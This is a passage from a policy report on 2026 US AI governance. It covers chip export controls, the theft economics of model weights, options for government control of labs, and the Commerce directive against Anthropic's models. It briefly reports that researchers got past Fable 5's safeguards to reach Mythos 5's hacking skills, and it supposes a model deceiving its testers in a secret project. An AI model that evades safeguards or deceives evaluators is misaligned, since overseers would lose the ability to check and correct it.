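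### Restricting or testing Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. Just Security lists an emergency declaration that would limit transactions involving them, a ban on their use in government systems, official warning letters and disclosure requirements. By November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering only a disclosure rule for American companies, partly to avoid angering industry or Beijing.

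A ban on use by American businesses would do little to stop misuse because, as Amodei points out, the criminals who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. It might reduce Chinese influence, but it would also take useful models away from companies, defenders and researchers. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, calls a ban indefensible and argues that the United States should compete by investing in talent and computing. The House chairmen's narrower ban on use in government and critical infrastructure is easier to defend, because a hidden fault in those systems could do far more damage than one in a customer-service chatbot.

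Another option is to apply the same safety test to American and Chinese models. Just Security proposes that every model pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the American market. China already makes American developers submit their models for content screening before offering them to its public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios notes that the United States has not yet set detailed standards for its own models.

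The same test would still affect American and Chinese developers differently. The government could forbid an American company to publish a model that failed, but it could only keep a Chinese model out of the American market. The Chinese developer could publish the weights elsewhere, and anyone willing to break American rules could download them. Losing American customers would also do little to deter a developer whose American users pay it nothing. Hawks could therefore object that the test would hold back American developers more than Chinese ones.

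For this reason Amodei says testing has to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China has its own interest in preventing an attack. Until China agrees, American testing can stop American companies from making the danger worse and keep untested models out of important systems, but it cannot keep criminals from getting a dangerous Chinese model.

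## Combining weight security with controls on chip exports

Someone who steals a frontier model still needs chips to run it, and a country short of chips has more to gain by stealing a model than by training one. Weight security and export controls therefore each make up for a weakness in the other. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022 with support from both China hawks and safety advocates, so the controls are also an example of what can happen to a policy whose supporters want it for different reasons.

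### What a thief can do with few chips or many

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 40 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and Moonshot recommends at least 64.

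The table shows roughly what a thief could do with a stolen model of that size. It assumes that each chip produces 500 tokens a second, shared among many requests, that an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, and that training a frontier model takes three months on 50,000 chips. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Chips | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| 64 | Run 640 agents at once |
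| 10,000 | Run 100,000 agents, enough for a large automated research programme |
| About 23,000 | Give 100 million people 10,000 tokens a day each, ignoring busy hours |
| 50,000 for three months | Train a successor |

A criminal gang could afford to rent 64 chips, which would cost about $140,000 a month at $3 per chip per hour. With $1 million, the most RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate, the gang could keep 640 agents hacking for seven months. A careful cloud company might ask who the customer was or notice the attacks, but the gang would have enough computing power. It could not train a successor model, because the training run in the table would take 195 years on 64 chips.

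A Chinese laboratory with 50,000 chips would have to use all of them for three months to build an equal model itself, and it would probably need many more for experiments beforehand. If it stole the model, it could immediately run 500,000 agents to do research. Export controls would still hold it back, since an American laboratory with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many agents. But the controls would no longer delay its access to such a model, and causing that delay is much of their purpose.

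Chip limits therefore reduce what a state gains from stealing model weights but hardly affect a small group that wants to do harm, so preventing misuse requires stopping the theft itself. A policy to keep a lead over China can use both chip controls and weight security. It needs weight security more as chip controls tighten, because a laboratory that cannot train a competitive model has a stronger reason to steal one.

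Chip export controls also become less effective as models need less computing power to run, and a thief can reduce that need further by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It has since expanded the controls "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

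In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered both chips and weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not, and more than 120 countries in between faced national caps.

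The part on weights required a licence to export closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, as well as some that foreign companies trained using American technology. It exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with less computing than the largest open one, which fits the reasoning behind nonproliferation.

Even if fully enforced, this control would not have replaced a security standard. An export rule binds the company that owns the weights, but thieves would ignore it. The rule could have penalized a developer for storing a model in a prohibited country, but it would not have required the developer to secure copies kept at home.

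Industry and several allies protested, mainly about the chip caps. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, removing the export classification for model weights and the legal definition of the term. American export regulations now contain detailed controls on chips but none written for weights, although the department restricted two Anthropic models through an individual order in June 2026.

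### Chip sales to China

Policy on selling chips to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

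Between then and May 2026, BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Alibaba's 75,000 chips would be enough for the training run in the table.

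Officials disagreed more about how fast to apply the rules than about the rules themselves. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

The approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, however. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released records are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the reason was that Beijing also required a licence to import them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries under this system in August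 and added that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each cost about $30,000, that was roughly 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

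Smuggling may have supplied China with more chips than legal sales did. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so the estimate can't be checked against them.

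### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country instead of buying them and bringing them to China. The same November rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

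The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The training run in the table would take over 16 years on that many chips, but they could still run about 7,600 agents.

The threshold counts the chips in one data centre or in several linked to share work. Training one model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the rule is well suited to preventing it. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so a thief could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. The rule therefore does much more to stop a Chinese company from training a rival model than to stop anyone from using a stolen one. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by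 training at home and running their models abroad. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### Where the measures stand in December 2026

Congress is considering three further bills, which leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last approval the bills needed was from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported his support on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century but has not yet passed this one.

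| Measure | What it does | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 sales to China | BIS decides on licences case by case | Still legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Capped chip exports worldwide and controlled some closed weights | Repealed on 19 November without ever being enforced |
| Remote-access rule | Limits Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | In force, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services to get a licence |
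| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to check where exported chips are | Part of the planned defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months | Part of the planned defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Part of the planned defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |

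The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose how to track chips. Each chip could answer a signal, with the delay showing roughly how far away it is. The department could also use inspections or statements from the companies that own the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him they could do it.

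Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, supports the bill's aim but finds the March version too weak. It allowed "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before inspectors arrived, and it gave the department up to a year to require any tracking. Rehman, who has no legal training and worries about how soon powerful AI will arrive, wanted inspections at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear monitoring.

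### Whose goal the controls serve

Moolenaar welcomed BIS's remote-access rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Amodei had defended the export controls in 2025 partly because a lead would give American developers time for safety work. Both men wanted China to have fewer chips, and they could support the controls without agreeing on what the lead was for.

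Toner now runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose research helped shape the controls. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in fields such as AI safety, she said there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". She thought this was partly because hostility to China was one of the few things Washington could agree on, so a proposal that would hurt China could win support without anyone saying how to tell whether it had worked.

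The official reasons also changed. Officials first cited military uses and human rights abuses. Toner found this an odd reason to restrict data-centre chips, since drones use much smaller ones and systems that recognise faces or speech do not need huge clusters. Officials then said the aim was to keep China from building very advanced AI, which she thought made more sense. Sacks later defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market. By that definition, every sale to China is progress, even to the point of supplying computing power that someone who wants to limit China's computing would want to withhold.

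The public debate often merges two goals: keeping large amounts of computing power away from terrorists and rogue states, and denying it to a great power such as China. Hendrycks and his co-authors separate them, and concentrate on the first while considering the second worth thinking about. They propose records of who owns each advanced chip, inspections of data centres, tamper-evident cameras, and chips that report their location. They expect China to cooperate because every major power benefits when the others keep track of their chips, just as the United States benefits when Russia keeps track of its nuclear material.

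The two goals call for different thresholds. Slowing China's training means limiting clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which regulators can find fairly easily. Keeping a stolen model from a terrorist group means noticing a cluster of 64 chips, which could sit in an ordinary server room or be rented from any of hundreds of cloud companies. A cluster that small falls below the November rule's limit of about 760 chips, and the rule covers only customers based in China and other embargoed countries. Requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, wherever they live, would do more to keep a stolen model from terrorists.

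### Where the coalition would split

A bargain with China would divide the two groups most sharply. If the United States wants China to slow down or accept safety tests, chips are one of the few things it can offer that China wants. A safety advocate who thinks an uncontrolled AI system would endanger everyone might gladly sell 100,000 older chips in return for limits that inspectors could check. Moolenaar has said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A hawk would add that China would keep the chips even if it broke the agreement. Selling them in small batches, each on the condition that China was still complying, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

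Such a bargain would also make weight security more important. In the earlier example, 100,000 extra chips could run a million more agents of any model China stole. The United States would therefore be safer if it secured its weights before relaxing its chip controls.

A second disagreement concerns chip tracking. Hawks want it to catch smugglers, while some safety advocates also hope that chips able to report their location could help verify an agreement with China. Under such an agreement, China would probably demand that its inspectors be allowed to count the chips in American data centres too, and hawks who voted to track exported chips have not agreed to that.

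Hawks themselves disagree about chip sales to third countries. Toner objected to a reported plan to send the United Arab Emirates hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. The companies involved argued that China would supply the country if the United States did not, but she pointed out that China could not make such chips. She also did not want to give that much computing power to an autocracy that bans political parties. A hawk who shares Sacks's view would approve of the sale because it ties the Gulf to American technology, while one who worries about smuggling would ask how many chips might end up serving Chinese companies.

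The November rule takes a middle position. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies based in the United States if the exporter files reports. American ownership is a sensible safeguard against smuggling but a much weaker one against the theft of weights. When an American developer runs its model in a data centre in Malaysia, a copy of the weights is probably stored there, within reach of local staff, suppliers and spies. No export rule currently sets conditions for protecting that copy.

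### The case for selling

Opponents of the controls argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell them gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market and a reason to improve. They think the controls provide a few years of advantage but create a permanent rival. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government also objects to the policy as a threat to those supply chains.

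Some evidence supports the opponents. According to James, Chinese-made chips dominated the country's market by August 2026, and Nvidia's withdrawal in November leaves them even less competition. But Toner says China's government had been planning to replace foreign chips since at least 2015, before the American chip controls, and that American action against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei a few years later confirmed its suspicions. She thinks the chip controls had some additional effect, but that its size is debatable.

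The H200 sales are the closest thing to a test of the dependence argument. Washington approved the sale of almost 880,000 chips, but Beijing let in only a small part of them. Offering to sell chips to a country evidently cannot keep it dependent if its government has decided against relying on them. The test has flaws, because the H200 was already a generation old and Beijing may have been holding out for a better chip. In 2025, when China had refused Nvidia chips on an earlier occasion, Toner suspected that the refusal might be a bargaining position.

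Chinese companies, on the other hand, still seem to want far more American chips than they can get. Their suppliers applied to export 3.4 million, and smugglers may have brought in close to a million. If Chinese chips were a full substitute, few buyers would go to this much trouble. This suggests that the controls still put Chinese laboratories at some disadvantage in 2026, though it does not show how long that will last.

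Both sides of the argument over chip sales have reason to support controls on the machines that make chips. Toner considers these controls the strongest part of the policy. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are made only by one company, which is Dutch, so China cannot buy them elsewhere. Without them, China has to keep relying on foreign chips, which is what supporters of chip sales say they want. Toner complains that the fight over chips has drawn attention away from equipment controls, and that officials have granted too many equipment licences.

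### What the chip controls teach about weight security

Nobody settled what the chip controls are meant to achieve, so people can read the same event as proof that they work or that they have failed. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips in one quarter and then stopped. Sacks would count the sales as a success and their end as a failure, while Moolenaar would say the reverse. Hendrycks would ask whether anyone could account for the chips, and a safety advocate who wants more time would ask whether American developers had used any of the delay for testing.

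A measure is also easy to discard when its goal is unstated. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights along with the chip caps that had caused most of the protest, and gave no separate reason for doing so in the summary it published with the repeal. If the rule had stated what the control was meant to prevent, officials would at least have had to explain why that no longer mattered or what would prevent it instead.

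This problem is even worse for weight security, because five years without a known theft could mean that the defences worked, that spies stole the weights undetected, or that China no longer needed to steal them. When a legislature sets up the programme, it can record whom the protections are meant to keep out and for how many months. It could then stop paying for protections that no longer delay those attackers, and argue for keeping the rest if a later administration wants to trade them away.

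## Deciding how much control to give the government

A private lab can improve its own security, but only a government can check the lab's new employees against intelligence files, intercept a foreign spy service's messages or threaten another country with retaliation. A lab that wants to keep out China's best hackers will probably need this help. How much control the government should get in exchange is harder to settle. The government could offer advice and ask for nothing, demand a say over which models the lab releases, or take over the research.

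### Six degrees of control

The table lists the main options from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Option | What it adds to security | Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading | Keeping a lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Warnings about spies, tests of defences | Works only at labs that accept it | Slows nobody down |
| Mandatory standards | A minimum that no lab can skip | Covers every dangerous American model | Protects the lead at some cost in speed |
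| Government evaluators inside labs | Early notice of which models need the most protection | Officials learn of a danger before release | Small gain, and more people with access |
| Licensing of release | Nothing, unless the licence has security conditions | Officials can keep a dangerous model off the market | Delays American sales while Chinese rivals keep selling |
| Classification of research | Criminal penalties for leaking methods | Hides dangerous details, and possibly warnings too | Protects methods but shuts out many foreign researchers |
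| Government-run project | The full protection of the state | Fewer developers to watch, but fewer outsiders watching | Strongest defence, possibly with slower research |

Voluntary help is the easiest option to agree on, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to offer it to data centres. But a company can refuse the help, or take the advice and not act on it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders understood the danger from spies perfectly well, but expected at most a light penalty for bad security and thought they would lose everything if they fell behind in the race. If that guess is right, only a standard that also bound their competitors would change their behaviour.

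Evaluators inside a lab do little to prevent theft, but they can warn the government about a dangerous model while the lab is still using it only internally. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need to be able to test for the worst dangers themselves, since companies should not be left to judge their own models and some tests require classified data. They would have democratic government, rather than the evaluators, decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

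The government would also need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement would work only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

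A licence to release a model comes too late to prevent most thefts. The weights are on the lab's servers for weeks or months before the lab applies for the licence, and stay there if the government refuses. A company close to automating AI research might never apply, because it could earn more by using the model itself. Licensing therefore protects weights only if it also covers internal use or makes good security a condition of approval.

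Classification would make some research secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act already does this for nuclear weapon designs, even those a private citizen works out. Applying the same rule to AI would raise a constitutional problem, because research papers are speech and the government would have to stop people from publishing them. In 1979 the government won a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case months later when a newspaper printed similar information. AI methods would be even harder to contain because most are already widely known. A narrow rule covering, for example, test results that explain how to make a pathogen would serve nonproliferation while restricting much less speech.

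### The case for bringing in the state

Reaching SL5 probably requires some government help, but Aschenbrenner saw the threat of foreign spies as grounds for a much larger government role. He predicted that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence to a startup once they understood what it could do. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

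Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the security company Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how such a project could succeed and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and lab researchers. They argue that the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does, because US agencies aren't allowed to spy on American companies and Chinese agencies can. National security professionals told them the race could end with China watching an American lab approach superintelligence, stealing what it needed, quietly sabotaging the lab's remaining work and having Chinese companies finish building it.

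Harris and Harris also report that lab insiders claimed states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The insiders are anonymous, and no public evidence has confirmed their claims. Harris and Harris's argument about construction time is stronger because it holds even if no theft has happened. Someone has to pay for secure buildings years before the threat is obvious, and companies have little commercial reason to do so.

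However, nationalising a lab would not make its equipment secure. Data centres depend on Chinese components, and the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan. A government project started now would have to buy the same parts, and Harris and Harris warn that some could contain hidden Chinese devices.

The state can also protect research without owning it. Contractors run the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, using cleared staff on government sites. An AI company could likewise keep its most dangerous model in a government-guarded building and run the rest of its business as before. Harris and Harris themselves leave open whether the government should nationalise labs or hire them.

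### The case against a national project

Hendrycks and his co-authors object that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes China would not respond. They think China would more likely see an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and try to steal from the project or sabotage it. Such a large project would also be hard to hide, and it would exclude the many researchers who could not get a security clearance.

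Losing these people would slow the work, and the earlier examples give a rough estimate of how much delay a hawk should accept. Suppose a national project ran at 90% of the labs' present speed for two years while China kept its pace. The United States would lose 2.4 months of its lead. If the project removed a 60% chance of a theft worth six months to China, it would save 3.6 months on average and be worth the delay. At 80% of present speed, the United States would lose 4.8 months, and the hawk would do better to leave the labs alone. A safety advocate might welcome slower American research in itself, but not the closer race it would bring.

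Secrecy would also remove most outside scrutiny. Journalists, academics and rival companies now find some of the faults that labs miss or conceal, and employees can warn the public. In a classified project, a researcher who thought the model was deceiving its testers could tell only people with clearance, whose careers might depend on the project's success.

People on all sides worry about the concentration of power, because a single project could put the most capable AI in the world under one chain of command. Harris and Harris, who want such a project, say that traditional checks and balances were not designed for this. They propose safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use the technology alone. The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring, because a president seldom has a use for a nuclear weapon but could use a superintelligent system every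 day, for surveillance or to gain an advantage over political opponents.

The government might also fail to keep the weights secure. The leaked hacking tools behind the WannaCry attack came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which would be an obvious choice to protect a national project. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even a voluntary testing programme would collect sensitive model details in federal systems, where they could attract attackers.

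### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI, but in June 2026 the United States tried both a light and a heavy form of control within ten days of each other. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's change of course to misbehaviour by advanced models, a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos.

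President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

- ask whether a model under development counts as covered;
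- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The order is about what people could do with a released model and sets no standard for protecting the weights from theft. Its tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

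### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had built Fable 5, a model for the general public, on top of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing Mythos 5's hacking skills. An American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past those safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-American staff. Anthropic could not check the nationalities of hundreds of millions of users on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

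*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. From what officials had told it, the company believed that the technique worked only in one narrow case and could get similar help from other public models, including GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted in this way.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular transaction. It often sends these to chip exporters about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

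The letter relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm identified several weaknesses:

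- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- Anthropic's foreign customers received answers over the internet, not files. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
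- The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but no court had settled these questions when the department began easing the controls. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

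A rule aimed at foreigners also cut off every American user, including the security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Even the organisations exempted on 26 June lost access for two weeks. Any government that wants to stop foreigners from using an online model will have the same problem unless developers first build a way to verify who their users are.

The controls also did not make the weights more secure, since the files stayed on the same servers. The controls could reduce misuse through Anthropic's service, which is a real but separate aim.

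Critics also questioned the motive for the June directive. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery", and noted that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting its product as a weapon. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

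Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process, set out in law, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Licensing without a licensing law

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had limited the release at the government's request. Lee (2026) observed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this suggested Anthropic was not a special case. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the order's voluntary tests had proved compulsory in practice.

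A company can hardly refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market overnight. But Just Security notes that a formal licensing scheme would need either an existing law, which the June order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The administration therefore got much of the effect of licensing without published criteria, deadlines or a clear right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this arrangement the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model's release.

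The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It is reasonable to keep a hacking test secret, since publishing it would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers, but that does not explain why the procedure has to be secret too. Developers cannot fix problems in advance if they don't know what officials will object to, and safety groups cannot check whether officials are looking for the right dangers.

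OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, warns that the limits could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. For a hawk, this drawback is greatest when a comparable Chinese model is already available, because foreign customers who are denied the American model can use the Chinese one instead.

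The administration has since gone back to persuasion. On 29 September it announced an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At a meeting in early December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

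### Who sits inside the labs and who can block a model

Safety groups had already rejected voluntary pledges as insufficient. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and respect for stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported that week would have let Washington block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026).

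*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could block one | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Two Democrats and a Republican |
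| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No advanced model may be released without approval | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

Only the SAFE draft would have government staff do the testing. They would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Testing this early matters for weight security because spies have the most to gain from unreleased models, and officials who know what such a model can do can insist on protecting it in time. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

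Private verifiers may find it easier than the government to hire skilled testers. But if labs can choose their verifier, strict verifiers will lose business to lenient ones unless the regulator checks their work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with part of this problem by having a new under secretary license and oversee verifiers. It also listed unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

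The MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the current informal system into law. It would require developers to get permission for every advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay harmless models too. Under the other bills, developers could release a model unless the government acted to stop them, so a slow regulator might let a dangerous model through. Hawks who worry about losing speed should prefer that risk to delays, while safety advocates who fear an irreversible mistake should prefer the delays.

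All the bills may come too late. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. That delay is more than twice the current gap between American and Chinese models, so by then a Chinese company might have published a model as capable as today's best American one.

### State protection with or without a brake

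Safety advocates and hawks can agree to let the NSA help a lab find spies, but they disagree about whether the government should also be able to stop the lab. Safety advocates want the government to have that power over any dangerous model, including one built by a patriotic American company with perfect security. Many hawks want the government to guard labs so that they can move faster, and think that giving it the power to stop them would help China.

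A government-run project would make this conflict worse. Officials can at least judge a private company's model from outside, but if the government builds the model to beat China, the same officials are responsible for both winning the race and deciding whether to halt the project. A safety advocate who supports a national project because it would end the race between American companies should therefore ask who outside the project could stop it. One answer would be an evaluation agency that reports to Congress, though its staff would need security clearances and legal protection from dismissal.

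The deepest forms of government control therefore suit neither side as well as they first appear to. The SL5 measures that only a state can provide are mostly protective, such as vetting staff and watching for foreign spies, and the government can offer them to private companies. It could offer this help on the condition that labs let evaluators in. The power to block a model could then belong to a different agency from the one that guards it. That agency would publish its criteria, and companies could appeal quickly to a court. Hawks would still object to the power, but companies would at least know in advance what could trigger it.

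Some people reject both positions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that a government able to hold up a company's products could extract political concessions, starting with reasonable safety requests and ending with control over what models may say. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives that fear some support, although nobody has shown that the dispute caused the June directive. Senator Bernie Sanders takes nearly the opposite view. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that he wants to ban superintelligence. Better security and a kill switch would not satisfy him, because he does not want anyone to build it.

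## Checking whether tighter security makes the US–China race worse

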